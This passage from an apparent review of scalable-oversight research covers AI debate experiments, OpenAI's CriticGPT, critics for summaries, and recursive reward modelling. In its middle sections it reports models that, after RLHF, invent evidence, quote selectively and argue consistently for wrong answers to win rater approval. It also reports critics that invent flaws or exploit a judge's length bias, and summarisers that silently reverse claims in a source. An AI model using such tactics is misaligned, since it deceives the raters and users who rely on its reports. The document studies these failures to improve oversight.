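| Judge accuracy | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% |
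| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Hearing both sides accounts for nearly all of debate's advantage on the easier questions and more than half of it on the harder ones. The judge was also no more accurate after two turns of debate than after one. These results leave only a small role for rebuttal, the part of a debate that most resembles a critique.

### Where debate helps model judges

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used language models as judges, which let them test debate on nine tasks. In three of these, including QuALITY, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters. The debaters were Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones.

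Debate beat consultancy across the tasks, but it is harder for debate to beat a judge who answers alone. When the debaters had an article that the judge lacked, every judge except the weakest was more accurate with debate than alone, though all the judges did best when they could read the article themselves. On the text tasks without an article, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear gain, and the weakest judge and Gemini 1.5 Pro were less accurate than when they answered alone. Kenton and colleagues suggest that ordinary training prepares models better for answering questions than for judging debates.

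They also examined cases in which the consultant, or one of the debaters, defended the answer it would have chosen itself. On the tasks with an article, this answer was right 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate with a consultant than with a debate. But when the answer was wrong, judges were much more likely to notice in a debate. A developer who trains a model on the judges' verdicts might therefore accept somewhat lower overall accuracy to catch more of the model's confident errors.

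### Does hiding the text create the benefit?

A sceptic can argue that debate succeeds in these experiments because the judge has not seen the text, so almost any source of true quotations would help. Kenton and colleagues' judges did even better when they were given the article. Khan and colleagues also found that the benefit of debate depended on the judge lacking information that the debaters had. When debaters and judge were copies of one model with the same information, debate did worse than ordinary prompting on nine of ten benchmarks. Debate also did not help when the debaters were more capable than the judge but had no extra information.

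Michael and colleagues reply that the hidden story simulates a gap in expertise. A person supervising a much more knowledgeable system would also have to rely on the information the system selected. Khan and colleagues add that hiding the text has a practical purpose, since a judge who can solve the problem alone may ignore the debate.

The reply is convincing when the judge's disadvantage is not having read something. A rater who would need 12 hours to read a book is in much the same position as Michael and colleagues' judges. The reply is weaker when the judge's disadvantage is in reasoning. A judge can understand the phrase "until March" at once, but may not be able to follow the decisive step of a difficult proof. Kenton and colleagues make the related criticism that experiments should include gaps in skill as well as in information.

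Choosing between two answers is easier for a judge than rating a summary, even when the document is long, because the judge knows that one answer is right and that someone is defending it. A summary contains many claims, and a competing summary may be just as flawed. Some correct answers are also hard to demonstrate with quotes, as was the case in 26% of the debates that Khan and colleagues' judges got wrong.

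### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges seldom have a view about the plot of an unfamiliar story. Michael and colleagues warned that debate might work less well on questions people have strong beliefs about, and two later studies tested this.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. The advocates were copies of GPT-4o, which received reference sources and cited them as evidence. Judges gave a verdict before and after each session. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies.

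Much of the difference came from people with mainstream views, who switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies but only 8.6% of debates. Sceptics were right after 69.0% of debates and 64.3% of consultancies, a difference that could be due to chance. The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* also covers climate claims and reports an advantage for debate of 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

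Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used no hidden text in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, relying on what the model already knew. The team recruited 507 people across five conditions. About half of them held a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Unlike Rahman and colleagues' judges, each person judged only one debate, so earlier debates could not influence the verdict.

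Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028) and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. This is the best evidence so far that debate without a hidden text can help people, but the benefit is modest. The debate group had more room to improve because it started well below the 50% expected from guessing, and it finished only a little above it. With about 100 people per condition, the nine-point gap in final accuracy between debate and consultancy has a standard error of about seven points. The evidence is stronger that debate improved people's judgments than that it beat consultancy.

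Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight given to more confident people, raised accuracy after debate to 65.3%. Group discussion of the debate did not improve on people's separate verdicts.

The debates had mixed effects on model judges. With no instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not quite statistically significant. If models respond this differently to the same debates, results from tests of rounds, rebuttals and quotations that used only model judges may not apply to people.

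## CriticGPT and the problem of invented flaws

OpenAI's 2022 critic had learned by imitating critiques that people wrote, and the researchers had no independent record of the flaws in most of the answers. In 2024 McAleese and colleagues addressed both limits with CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4 that looks for bugs in computer code written by ChatGPT. People planted bugs in the code, so the team knew what a good critique should mention, and the team used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that people rated highly. CriticGPT found many more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did, but it also reported more bugs that did not exist.

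### Training a critic on planted bugs

The method has five steps:

1. A contractor takes code that ChatGPT wrote for a real request and inserts a subtle bug. The contractor describes the bug as if they had found it in a code review, and checks that an existing critic misses it in at least one of three attempts.
2. The same contractor compares four critiques of the altered code. Three come from models and the fourth is the contractor's own description. The contractor rates each from 1 to 7 on several questions, such as whether it mentions the planted bug and whether it contains a petty or false complaint, and then gives an overall rating.
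3. A reward model learns to predict the overall ratings.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the critic towards critiques with a high predicted rating.
5. When someone uses the critic, a search procedure generates many critiques of the same code and picks one.

One of the paper's examples starts with a Python function that makes several separate empty lists. The altered version puts the same list in every position, so a change at one position appears at all of them. It is shorter and still runs, which makes the bug easy to miss.

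The 2022 team used its misleading summaries, which contained planted flaws, only to test its critic. McAleese and colleagues trained their critic with planted flaws because raters often can't tell whether an obscure complaint is true, or what a critique has missed. Raters agreed more often about which of two critiques was better when they had a description of a planted bug. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

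A planted bug provides ground truth for only part of a critique. ChatGPT's original code may have had bugs of its own, so raters still had to judge whether the other complaints were real. They agreed less about whether a critique contained petty complaints than about whether it mentioned the planted bug.

### What people and the critic found

The team tested CriticGPT on planted bugs and on natural bugs that ChatGPT had made and an earlier rater had caught. The natural bugs were less severe than the planted ones and easier for people to find. The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who rated answers for ChatGPT's training, and had a median of five years' experience with Python. They typically spent about fifty minutes on each critique and could run the code. Reviewers who had CriticGPT's help started from a critique it had written, which they could edit, cut or extend.

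McAleese and colleagues plot the shares of bugs caught and invented without printing the percentages, but the order is clear. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more planted bugs than people working alone. People wrote much more thorough critiques with CriticGPT's help than without it, though no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. People alone made the fewest false or petty complaints, then people with help, then CriticGPT, then ChatGPT.

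The team does give figures for how often raters preferred one critique to another. On planted bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On natural bugs the margins were smaller:

| Comparison on natural bugs | Share preferring the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT or a person alone | 62.8% |
| A person with CriticGPT or a person alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT or ChatGPT | 62.7% |

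Each figure has a margin of about two to three points in the paper's 69% confidence intervals, so the first two results are too close to show whether adding a person made the critiques better or worse overall. *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of the study, states that people with help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This is the 60.4% in the table, which is based on which critique a second person preferred and does not directly measure whether either reviewer judged the code correctly.

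McAleese and colleagues think people did poorly on their own mainly because they wrote shorter reviews. Some also did not know a particular Python library, and some bugs were hard. The team accepts that better programmers could surely beat the models.

The study also complicates the 2022 finding that the model detected more flaws than it could state. The team trained separate models, called discriminators, to tell altered code from unaltered code. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critiques still mentioned the planted bug about 54% of the time. As in the 2022 tests, the comparison favours the critic, because a person picks out the real flaw from its suggestions. Even so, the result shows that a discriminator's score doesn't reliably measure everything a model could say about a flaw.

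### Thoroughness against invention

A critic that lists more problems is more likely to mention the real one, and also more likely to make something up. CriticGPT's search procedure lets its users choose a balance. The critic comments on passages that it quotes from the code, and the search forces it to quote further passages so that some critiques are longer than it would otherwise write. From 28 samples, the search then picks the critique with the highest value of

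reward model's score + λ × number of quoted passages

Suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 1.0, and another has five comments and a score of 0.4. The longer one is chosen if λ is above 0.2, since its three extra comments have to make up the 0.6 difference in score. In the standard setting, CriticGPT comments on four passages on average.

On natural bugs, people using CriticGPT made fewer false or petty complaints than CriticGPT alone did at any setting, at a similar level of thoroughness. This is because they often deleted its comments but seldom added their own. As a hypothetical example, suppose CriticGPT makes 400 comments on 100 programs, of which 250 are sound and 150 are false or petty. If reviewers delete 90 of the bad comments and 10 of the sound ones, then add 10 sound comments of their own, the final critiques still have 250 sound comments but only 60 bad ones.

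Deleting comments can't reveal a bug that the critic missed. To catch more bugs than CriticGPT, reviewers would have had to find the missed ones themselves, and their results without help suggest that they would have found few. They could still recognise many false alarms, which takes less skill than finding a subtle bug.

Like the 2022 raters, however, reviewers with help made more false and petty complaints than reviewers working alone. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labeling mistakes after reading about bugs that CriticGPT invented.

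McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance between catching bugs and inventing flaws would produce the best training data. To find out, they would have had to collect ratings and train a separate model at each setting, which was too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models, but warned that critics could also introduce consistent new biases into the ratings.

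For a code reviewer that OpenAI later deployed, the company chose to miss somewhat more bugs in return for fewer false alarms. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that CriticGPT itself was unsuitable for deployment. Their reasoning about false alarms applies to any critic with a human reader. Let p be the probability that a comment is correct, S the cost it saves if it is, V the cost of checking it and F the damage if it is false. The comment is worth showing if

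pS − V − (1 − p)F > 0, or p > (V + F)/(S + F)

If a correct comment saves 20 minutes, checking takes 2, and a false alarm wastes another 4, a comment is worth checking when it has more than a 25% chance of being right. Trębacz and colleagues argue that over-sensitivity is acceptable in automatic checks used in training, but that people will stop using a reviewer that wastes their time.

### Answers that a first rater called flawless

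McAleese and colleagues also tested a version of CriticGPT without the search procedure on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had marked as flawless. Most of this data was for tasks other than programming. When CriticGPT's critique identified a problem, a contractor who could see the critique reviewed the answer. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor rated supposedly flawless answers this poorly only 6% of the time.

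The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, while the 6% covers flawless-rated answers in general. If CriticGPT had objected to a quarter of the answers, its critiques would have led contractors to downgrade 24% of that quarter, or 6% of the total, the same share as without critiques. The paper does not give the share of answers CriticGPT objected to. The fourfold difference may therefore arise both because CriticGPT picked out answers that were worse to begin with and because it helped contractors see what was wrong with them.

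The contractors had also read the critique before they decided, so some may have accepted a false complaint. The result is encouraging for prose because a critic trained almost entirely on code raised objections that people accepted on other tasks. But the evidence is limited, because the team did not report results for summaries or document-based answers separately, and this test had no planted flaws to show which objections were right.

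### A direct test of accuracy

McAleese and colleagues also tried to measure the accuracy of people's verdicts. They gave contractors two solutions to a programming-contest problem, one that passed a set of automatic tests, and so counted as correct, and one that failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and could not run the code. Critiques of both solutions did not significantly help them.

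The team suspects that the critic had too little computing power. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve problems this hard, while the critic, an early version without the search procedure, had only one attempt at each critique. Even so, this is the second time OpenAI's most direct test of accuracy found no clear benefit, after the comparisons that Saunders and colleagues abandoned in 2022. The evidence for CriticGPT is much stronger on finding bugs than on reaching correct verdicts.

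### Why summaries are harder than code

McAleese and colleagues chose code partly because it is easier to tell whether a reported problem in code is real and important. In the list example, anyone can change one list and see the others change, but there is no equivalent test for a summary.

Some flaws in a summary are a matter of degree. If a summary of the Harwick article said that the council voted to close the pool "despite some opposition", that would be true, but a reader would not guess that four of the nine councillors had opposed it. One rater might call this misleading and another a fair way to save space, and no fact in the article would settle their disagreement.

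An experimenter can easily plant an omission, for example by deleting the March deadline from a good summary, but the omission is a flaw only if the deadline matters to the reader. The deadline matters a great deal to a parent with a child in swimming lessons and hardly at all to someone interested in the council's budget. CriticGPT's format is also poorly suited to omissions, because it attaches each comment to a quotation from the answer, and missing text can't be quoted.

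In summaries, it is also harder to separate whether a criticism is important from whether it is true. The complaint that the Harwick summary leaves out the day of the vote is accurate, but few readers would care, and deleting false comments would not remove it. OpenAI notes another limitation: its work covers errors a critic can point to in one place, while real mistakes may be spread across an answer. For example, a summary can mislead by what it emphasises, even if no single sentence is wrong.

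Planting only flaws that are easy to define would not solve this. CriticGPT learned not to report kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. A summary critic trained on planted contradictions, such as an inserted "unanimously", might likewise learn not to report that a summary omits a deadline.

Checking a comment also takes longer when the source is long. In the earlier example, a comment that took 2 minutes to check was worth showing if it had a 25% chance of being right. If the rater had to search a report for 14 minutes to confirm that nothing in it supported a claim, the comment would need a 75% chance.

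### Critics for text since 2025

Several newer projects train critics with less help from people. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards a code critic when its feedback leads to programs that run correctly, and argues that CriticGPT's dependence on human critiques limits its scale. In *SPC* (2025), a model plants the errors, as McAleese and colleagues had proposed. It inserts a mistake into a chain of reasoning, and a second model, the critic, tries to find it. If the critic succeeds, it gains a point and the first model loses one. *Critique-RL* (2025) trains a critic first to tell good answers from bad ones and then to give useful feedback, learning from the success of revisions much as other critics do.

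Critics for summaries still depend on human labels. In *HARPO*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter critic on RAGTruth, a collection of model-written summaries and answers in which people had marked every unsupported passage. The critic earns one point for using the right format. If it also correctly decides whether the text has an unsupported passage, it earns up to one more based on how well the words it marks overlap with the human marking. *SOPO* (2026) uses a similar reward on the same collection but averages it over several rounds, which rewards the critic for correcting its mistakes early.

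The overlap is an F1 score counted in characters, so longer flaws count for more. In the Harwick summary, "unanimously" has 11 characters and "visitor numbers had been falling for years" has 42. A critic that marked only the second would score 0.88, and one that marked only the first would score 0.34, although the first is a plain contradiction and the second may be true. As with SCRPO's score, the missing deadline does not count.

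On the summaries in RAGTruth, the critics differ greatly in how they balance missed flaws against false alarms. If R is the share of flawed summaries a critic flags and P is the share of its flags that are correct, it flags 100R(1/P − 1) sound summaries for every 100 flawed ones in the collection:

| Critic | Flawed summaries flagged | Flags that are correct | Sound summaries flagged per 100 flawed |
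|---|---|---|---|
| HARPO's critic | 61% | 81% | 14 |
| Same model, trained by imitation | 57% | 79% | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 50% | 85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 97% | 32% | 206 |

A rater working with DeepSeek's model would see nearly every flawed summary flagged, along with about two false alarms for each. HARPO's critic would waste far less of the rater's time but miss 39 of every 100 flawed summaries. Most of the difference from GPT-4o comes from training on this collection, since imitation made the critic nearly as cautious as reinforcement learning did. Imitation did slightly better on document-based answers, with an F1 of 70.5 against 67.8 for reinforcement learning. The false-alarm counts may also be too high, because they include any real errors that a critic found but the annotators missed.

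Other critics write their objections as part of choosing between two answers. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents Critic-RM, a reward model that writes a critique of an answer before scoring it. It learns by supervised fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning. To produce the training data, a model writes ten critiques of each of two answers, each with a score from 1 to 10, and the method keeps the pair only if the answer people preferred has the higher average score. The model then merges the critiques or picks the best two for training. On RewardBench, a collection of human and other preference labels, accuracy rose from 86.4% for an ordinary reward model to 90.5% for the version that picks the best critiques. On a separate set of preferences between answers to questions, it rose only from 58.3% to 60.2%.

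A critique can pass Critic-RM's first filter for the wrong reason. If people preferred a Harwick summary because it included the March deadline, a critique that praised its smooth style and gave it a high score would still help keep the pair. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to reinforcement learning that rewards only the final choice. With just two options, a critic can often choose correctly even when its critique is bad, and training then reinforces that critique.

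Their remedy uses 12,000 comparisons with human critiques and 48,000 without. A second model learns from the human critiques to list the key points that a good critique of each pair should make. If a critique gets m points right, omits u and misstates e, its quality is

q = 2m/(2m + u + 2e)

and a critic that chooses the right answer earns 1 + λq, where λ sets the weight of the critique's quality. With four key points, a critique that gets two right and omits two has a quality of 4/6, or 0.67. If it omits one and misstates one, its quality falls to 4/7, or 0.57. EnGRICH chose the preferred answer more often than its rivals on seven benchmarks.

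HARPO, Critic-RM and EnGRICH all report how well their critics match existing human labels. McAleese and colleagues also gave CriticGPT's critiques to people and studied what those people wrote with their help. This difference matters most for invented flaws, because a critic can invent a flaw and still choose the right answer. EnGRICH's formula counts only the key points on the list. If the school was not a key point and the final choice was right, a critique could wrongly claim that the Harwick summary names the wrong school without lowering its score, but a rater would still have to check the claim against the article.

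## When training on human approval makes wrong answers more convincing

Contractors deliberately made the bugs they planted for CriticGPT hard to spot. Training on human approval may also make a model's mistakes harder to spot, without anyone intending it, as Saunders and colleagues warned in 2022. Critiques would then have to alert people to the mistakes they are most inclined to accept. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes mistakes harder to spot in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024).

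### More approval, same accuracy

Their main test used QuALITY, the same collection of questions about long passages that the debate experiments used. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong answer. A version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters picked an answer and wrote an argument for it. Wen and colleagues trained it with RLHF twice, using a different reward model each time. The first reward model learned from 8,525 human judgments of such arguments, taken from Khan and colleagues' debate study. The second learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two chatbots and pick the better reply.

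Thirty-five experienced readers judged answers to 250 questions without knowing whether the model had produced them before or after training. They could consult the passage but had three minutes per verdict. They earned $3 for a right verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. They stated how confident they were in the model's answer, and confidence above 50% counted as approval.

Approval rose by 6.0 percentage points with the first reward model and 9.4 with the second, while the model's accuracy barely changed. The raters' verdicts became less accurate:

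| Source of the reward model's data | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate study | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both times, so the rise is not due to a change in which questions it got wrong.

The figures also indicate which verdicts changed. If accuracy stays the same, each extra approval of a wrong answer adds one approval and one wrong verdict, while each extra approval of a right answer adds one approval and removes one wrong verdict. The rise in approved wrong answers, per 100 answers, is therefore half the sum of the two changes:

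- debate study: (6.0 + 15.6)/2 ≈ 11 more wrong answers approved, and about 5 fewer right ones
- Chatbot Arena: (9.4 + 7.4)/2 ≈ 8 more wrong answers approved, and about 1 more right one

With the first reward model, raters also became worse at recognising right answers and did worse than chance. In programming, raters approved 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%.

### How the wrong answers persuaded

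The model invented evidence both before and after training, but raters found the evidence it invented after training more convincing. On a question about funding for open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong answer with what looked like quoted economic estimates, and a rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

The trained model also quoted selectively. One question was whether the Belphins, who rule the Earth in a science fiction story, are robots or aliens. The model wrongly argued that they were aliens from another solar system, quoting passages that seemed to support this, and a rater accepted the argument.

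The arguments also became more consistent. Before training, the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which revealed the mistake. After training, it defended one answer throughout. Some of its arguments contained a false step that was easy to miss. In one, the model claimed that hybrid journals must follow "green" open-access practices because they let authors pay to make an article open access. The conclusion does not follow, but a rater found the logic reasonable.

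Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the errors from the model's internal activity. They adapted a probe that had worked on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared. Given one flawed and one sound output from that model, the probe would rank them correctly 99.3% of the time, but it did little better than guessing on the models trained with RLHF.

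Changing the reward worked better. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model only for choosing the right answer, its accuracy rose, and approval of wrong answers increased much less than before. Its explanations were generally unconvincing because they didn't affect the reward, and raters often said they were unsure. But this approach requires developers to know the right answers in advance, and they usually don't when they ask people to rate summaries.

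### Objections to the experiment

Three minutes is far too short to read a QuALITY passage carefully. Wen and colleagues followed earlier studies in setting this limit, and their raters used the full time both before and after training. Because the limit stayed the same, it cannot by itself explain the increase. Raters with more time might still have caught more of the persuasive errors, but the study did not test this.

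*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) raises a more serious objection, based on the study's code. The reward models never received the passage, so they could not check an argument against it. The model in training received only the opening of each passage, and GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of these extracts were too short to answer the question. A model that can't work out the right answer can increase its reward only by arguing more persuasively. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model ended up choosing the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of questions.

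They then gave both models the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. With a general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the text therefore explains most of the gain, but the newer model or the new prompts must explain why accuracy stopped falling.

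Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real raters also have limited information, and that the judges in Khan and colleagues' study had not read the stories either. Chandna and colleagues answered that the original paper does not explain this choice, and that Khan and colleagues' judges had other help, such as verified quotations.

The objection seriously weakens the study as evidence about ordinary RLHF, which the paper says it tested. But the raters did make mistakes, and those mistakes show what can happen when the reward comes from a judge who does not check the source. A rater who skims a long report before judging its summary is in a similar position.

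Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the test with people, so it is unknown whether their model's remaining errors became more convincing. If approval of wrong answers had risen from 47% to 70%, as in the original study, raters would have approved 24 of the 51 wrong answers in every 100 before training and 20 of the 28 afterwards. Fewer errors would have got through, even though each one was harder to catch.

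### Summaries that change what a document says

A model may also misreport a source because the source conflicts with what it learned in training. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* with 940 pairs of short documents. The documents in each pair are identical except for the claim they present as the conclusion of a large study. In one pair, one document concludes that infants should sleep on their backs, and the other that they should sleep on their stomachs.

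The model's task is to summarise the document, so a faithful summary reports even the dangerous claim as written. It may add a clearly separate note that the claim is wrong. The main measure is

gap = % faithful when the model agrees with the claim − % faithful when it disagrees

All 22 models and training versions had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Zahraei and colleagues also tried adding an explicit instruction to report only what the document states:

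| Model | Faithful when it agrees | Faithful when it disagrees | Disagrees, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 66.7% | 75.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.7% | 69.6% | 86.8% |
| GPT-4o | 99.1% | 78.6% | 96.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.0% | 83.2% | 97.0% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 96.4% | 73.2% | 68.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 97.4% | 86.7% | 80.1% |

The instruction helped most models but made some worse. Before it was added, Gemma often reported a claim accurately and gave a separate warning. With the instruction, which also ruled out adding any knowledge or opinion, Gemma's faithfulness on claims about social groups fell by 26 points.

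Readers would notice some of these failures, such as refusals. On claims related to safety or prejudice, Claude Sonnet refused 47% of the time and reversed the claim without warning only 1% of the time. A 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 silently reversed 47% of such claims. GPT-4o sometimes silently reversed claims even with the instruction. When a document concluded that nuclear radiation always kills immediately at any dose, GPT-4o wrote that the study had found evidence refuting this.

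Much of the problem appeared during preference training. Before direct preference optimisation, the method that SCRPO adapts, the large Tulu model had silently reversed only 6% of the safety-related claims. Tulu's reward model still preferred the faithful response in most pairs, 79% on safety-related claims and 97% on contested topics such as politics. When Zahraei and colleagues repeated preference training for the smaller Tulu model using faithful summaries as the preferred examples, its gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. They did not measure whether the model became less safe in other ways.

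The documents were artificial, and few real studies conclude that infants should sleep on their stomachs. Zahraei and colleagues also had seven models summarise 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation. With a plain request, 37% to 46% of the summaries were unfaithful, but across all the tests on these posts, the models silently reversed a claim in only 2 of 4,592 responses. With the plain request, the models most often failed by softening the claim, for example by writing "claims" where the source was certain. Some readers would consider that a fair way to report an anonymous post. The study had no matching posts with true claims, so it can't rule out that the models soften those too.

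An attempt to extend part of the study to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 produced no usable outputs, so the results may not hold for newer models. The study also did not test whether people notice the changes.

### Critics with the writer's blind spots

If training leads a model to reverse a claim in a summary, a copy of that model may accept the reversal when asked to criticise the summary. One variation of Zahraei and colleagues' test comes close to this case. Models had to decide whether a document supported a claim that the document made, which is the basic question when checking whether a summary is faithful. The gap remained, at 37 points for Claude Sonnet, 23 for GPT-4o and only 7 for DeepSeek-V3.

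The study also has evidence that a model can avoid this mistake. A version of Qwen 2.5 labelled all the summaries for faithfulness, and in a sample of 100 its verdicts always matched the majority of five people. It was from a model family that the study wasn't testing, and it was told which claim to judge and that the claim might be deliberately false. A critic may therefore need to be a different model, to have more precise instructions, or both.

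Other tests, mostly outside summarisation, distinguish between these possibilities better. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how often models corrected an error in their own output with how often they corrected the same error when it was presented as someone else's. On average, their success rate was 64.5% lower when the error was their own. The gap does not come from missing knowledge, so giving the text to a fresh copy of the model as someone else's work may be enough to remove it.

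A fresh copy of the model that wrote an answer cannot supply knowledge that the model lacked. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about sound recordings, all but two of the critic models judged their own reasoning less accurately than that of other models, and the gap was large for some of the strongest critics. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that models gain more when the checker comes from another model family, but a strong model's errors may also be harder for any critic to find.

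*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by fresh copies of the same model found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by a different model raised this to 56.7%. Of the errors that either the same model or a different one found, both found only 41%. The same model did better on code, while a different model did better on the tutorials.

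The mixed pair did not significantly outperform two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so its advantage may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from the difference between models. The experiment shows that two models overlook different things, but because the errors were planted, it does not show that a model overlooks its own mistakes.

### Training the critic as hard as the writer

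A critic from another model family may still fall behind if training keeps making the writer more persuasive but leaves the critic unchanged. One response is to train them together. In the mathematics experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a single model was both writer and critic. The writer's reward was the share of the judge's votes that favoured its solution, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. When a trick fooled the judge, the critic therefore had more to gain by exposing it.

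Without a critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, it reached 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the difference. The stability matters more than the higher peak, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

The critic also gets this reward when it persuades the judge that a correct solution is wrong. In early runs, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long text. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain its objections. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also discusses a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the writer became more accurate but the critic exploited the judge with spurious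 critiques.

Rewarding critics for matching human critiques does not remove the problem. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a critic that was rewarded for each human point it covered and learned to write far too many critiques. When the researchers also penalised unmatched points, a critic trained for long enough kept repeating the same critique. Its critique reward rose while its choices between answers got worse.

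Training a model to criticise may also improve its answers without making it a useful critic of them. After this training, the model in *Critique-Coder* (2025) wrote better programs. But when it wrote ten solutions to each problem and criticised each one 64 times, its critiques did not help pick a better solution.

There is less evidence on text. The debaters in the 2024 self-play study were trained on QuALITY stories, but they argued for assigned answers before a model judge. None of these experiments trained a summariser and its critic together and then tested whether people became better at judging the summaries. Persuasive but false critiques may be a greater risk in summarisation than in mathematics. A critic rewarded for persuading hurried raters benefits most from the objections that take longest to refute, such as a false complaint that nothing in a 200-page report supports a claim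 in its summary.

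## Critiques of critiques

When a critic falsely objects that nothing in a 200-page report supports a claim, a second critic can save the rater a long search by quoting the passage that does. If the objection is true, there is no such passage to quote, and the rater has to rely on the second critic's failure to find one, which is strong evidence only if the second critic searched well.

A second critique can also mislead the rater. Suppose 70 of 100 critiques are valid, and a rater accepts 63 of those and 18 of the 30 invalid ones, so about 78% of the accepted critiques are valid. If second critiques persuade the rater to drop 12 of the accepted invalid critiques and 6 of the valid ones, the valid share rises to 57 out of 63, or about 90%, but the rater has dismissed six real flaws.

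### Recursive reward modelling

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed a general plan for tasks whose results people cannot judge alone. They called it recursive reward modelling. Each round trains a system with RLHF, and that system then helps people give feedback in the next round. With summaries, three rounds might go like this:

1. People judge critiques of critiques without help. Their verdicts train a second-level critic.
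2. People judge critiques of summaries with the second-level critic's help. Their verdicts train a first-level critic.
3. People judge summaries with the first-level critic's help. Their verdicts train the summariser.

Leike and colleagues give the example of a system that writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take a user far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each assistant's task is simpler and narrower than writing the novel, and the plan depends on tasks becoming simpler and narrower at every level. It also assumes that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues accept that this can fail for yes-or-no questions, but argue that it holds again when the user also asks for an explanation.

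Together, the assistants must cover every aspect of the task. If they check a summary's faithfulness but not its coverage, training may produce summaries that omit details such as deadlines. Leike and colleagues suggest having one system propose how to divide up the evaluation and another point out what the proposal misses.

Errors may also build up. A second-level critic that defends petty objections would distort the training of the first-level critic, and that critic would then distort the ratings of summaries. Leike and colleagues left open whether training could correct such mistakes, for example by using several assistants or teaching them to look for errors. Wu and colleagues' book summariser, a variant of this plan, did accumulate errors from level to level. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes experiments with four games. Debate was the most successful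 method of oversight in a chain of overseers, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

Saunders and colleagues saw their 2022 experiment as a preliminary two-level test of the plan, with a critic and a summariser. The next steps would be to train the summariser on assisted ratings and then train "critiquers of critiquers", but the study did neither. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike wrote that the result had made him much more optimistic about recursive reward modelling, because helping people evaluate had proved easier than he expected.

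### The analogy with complexity theory

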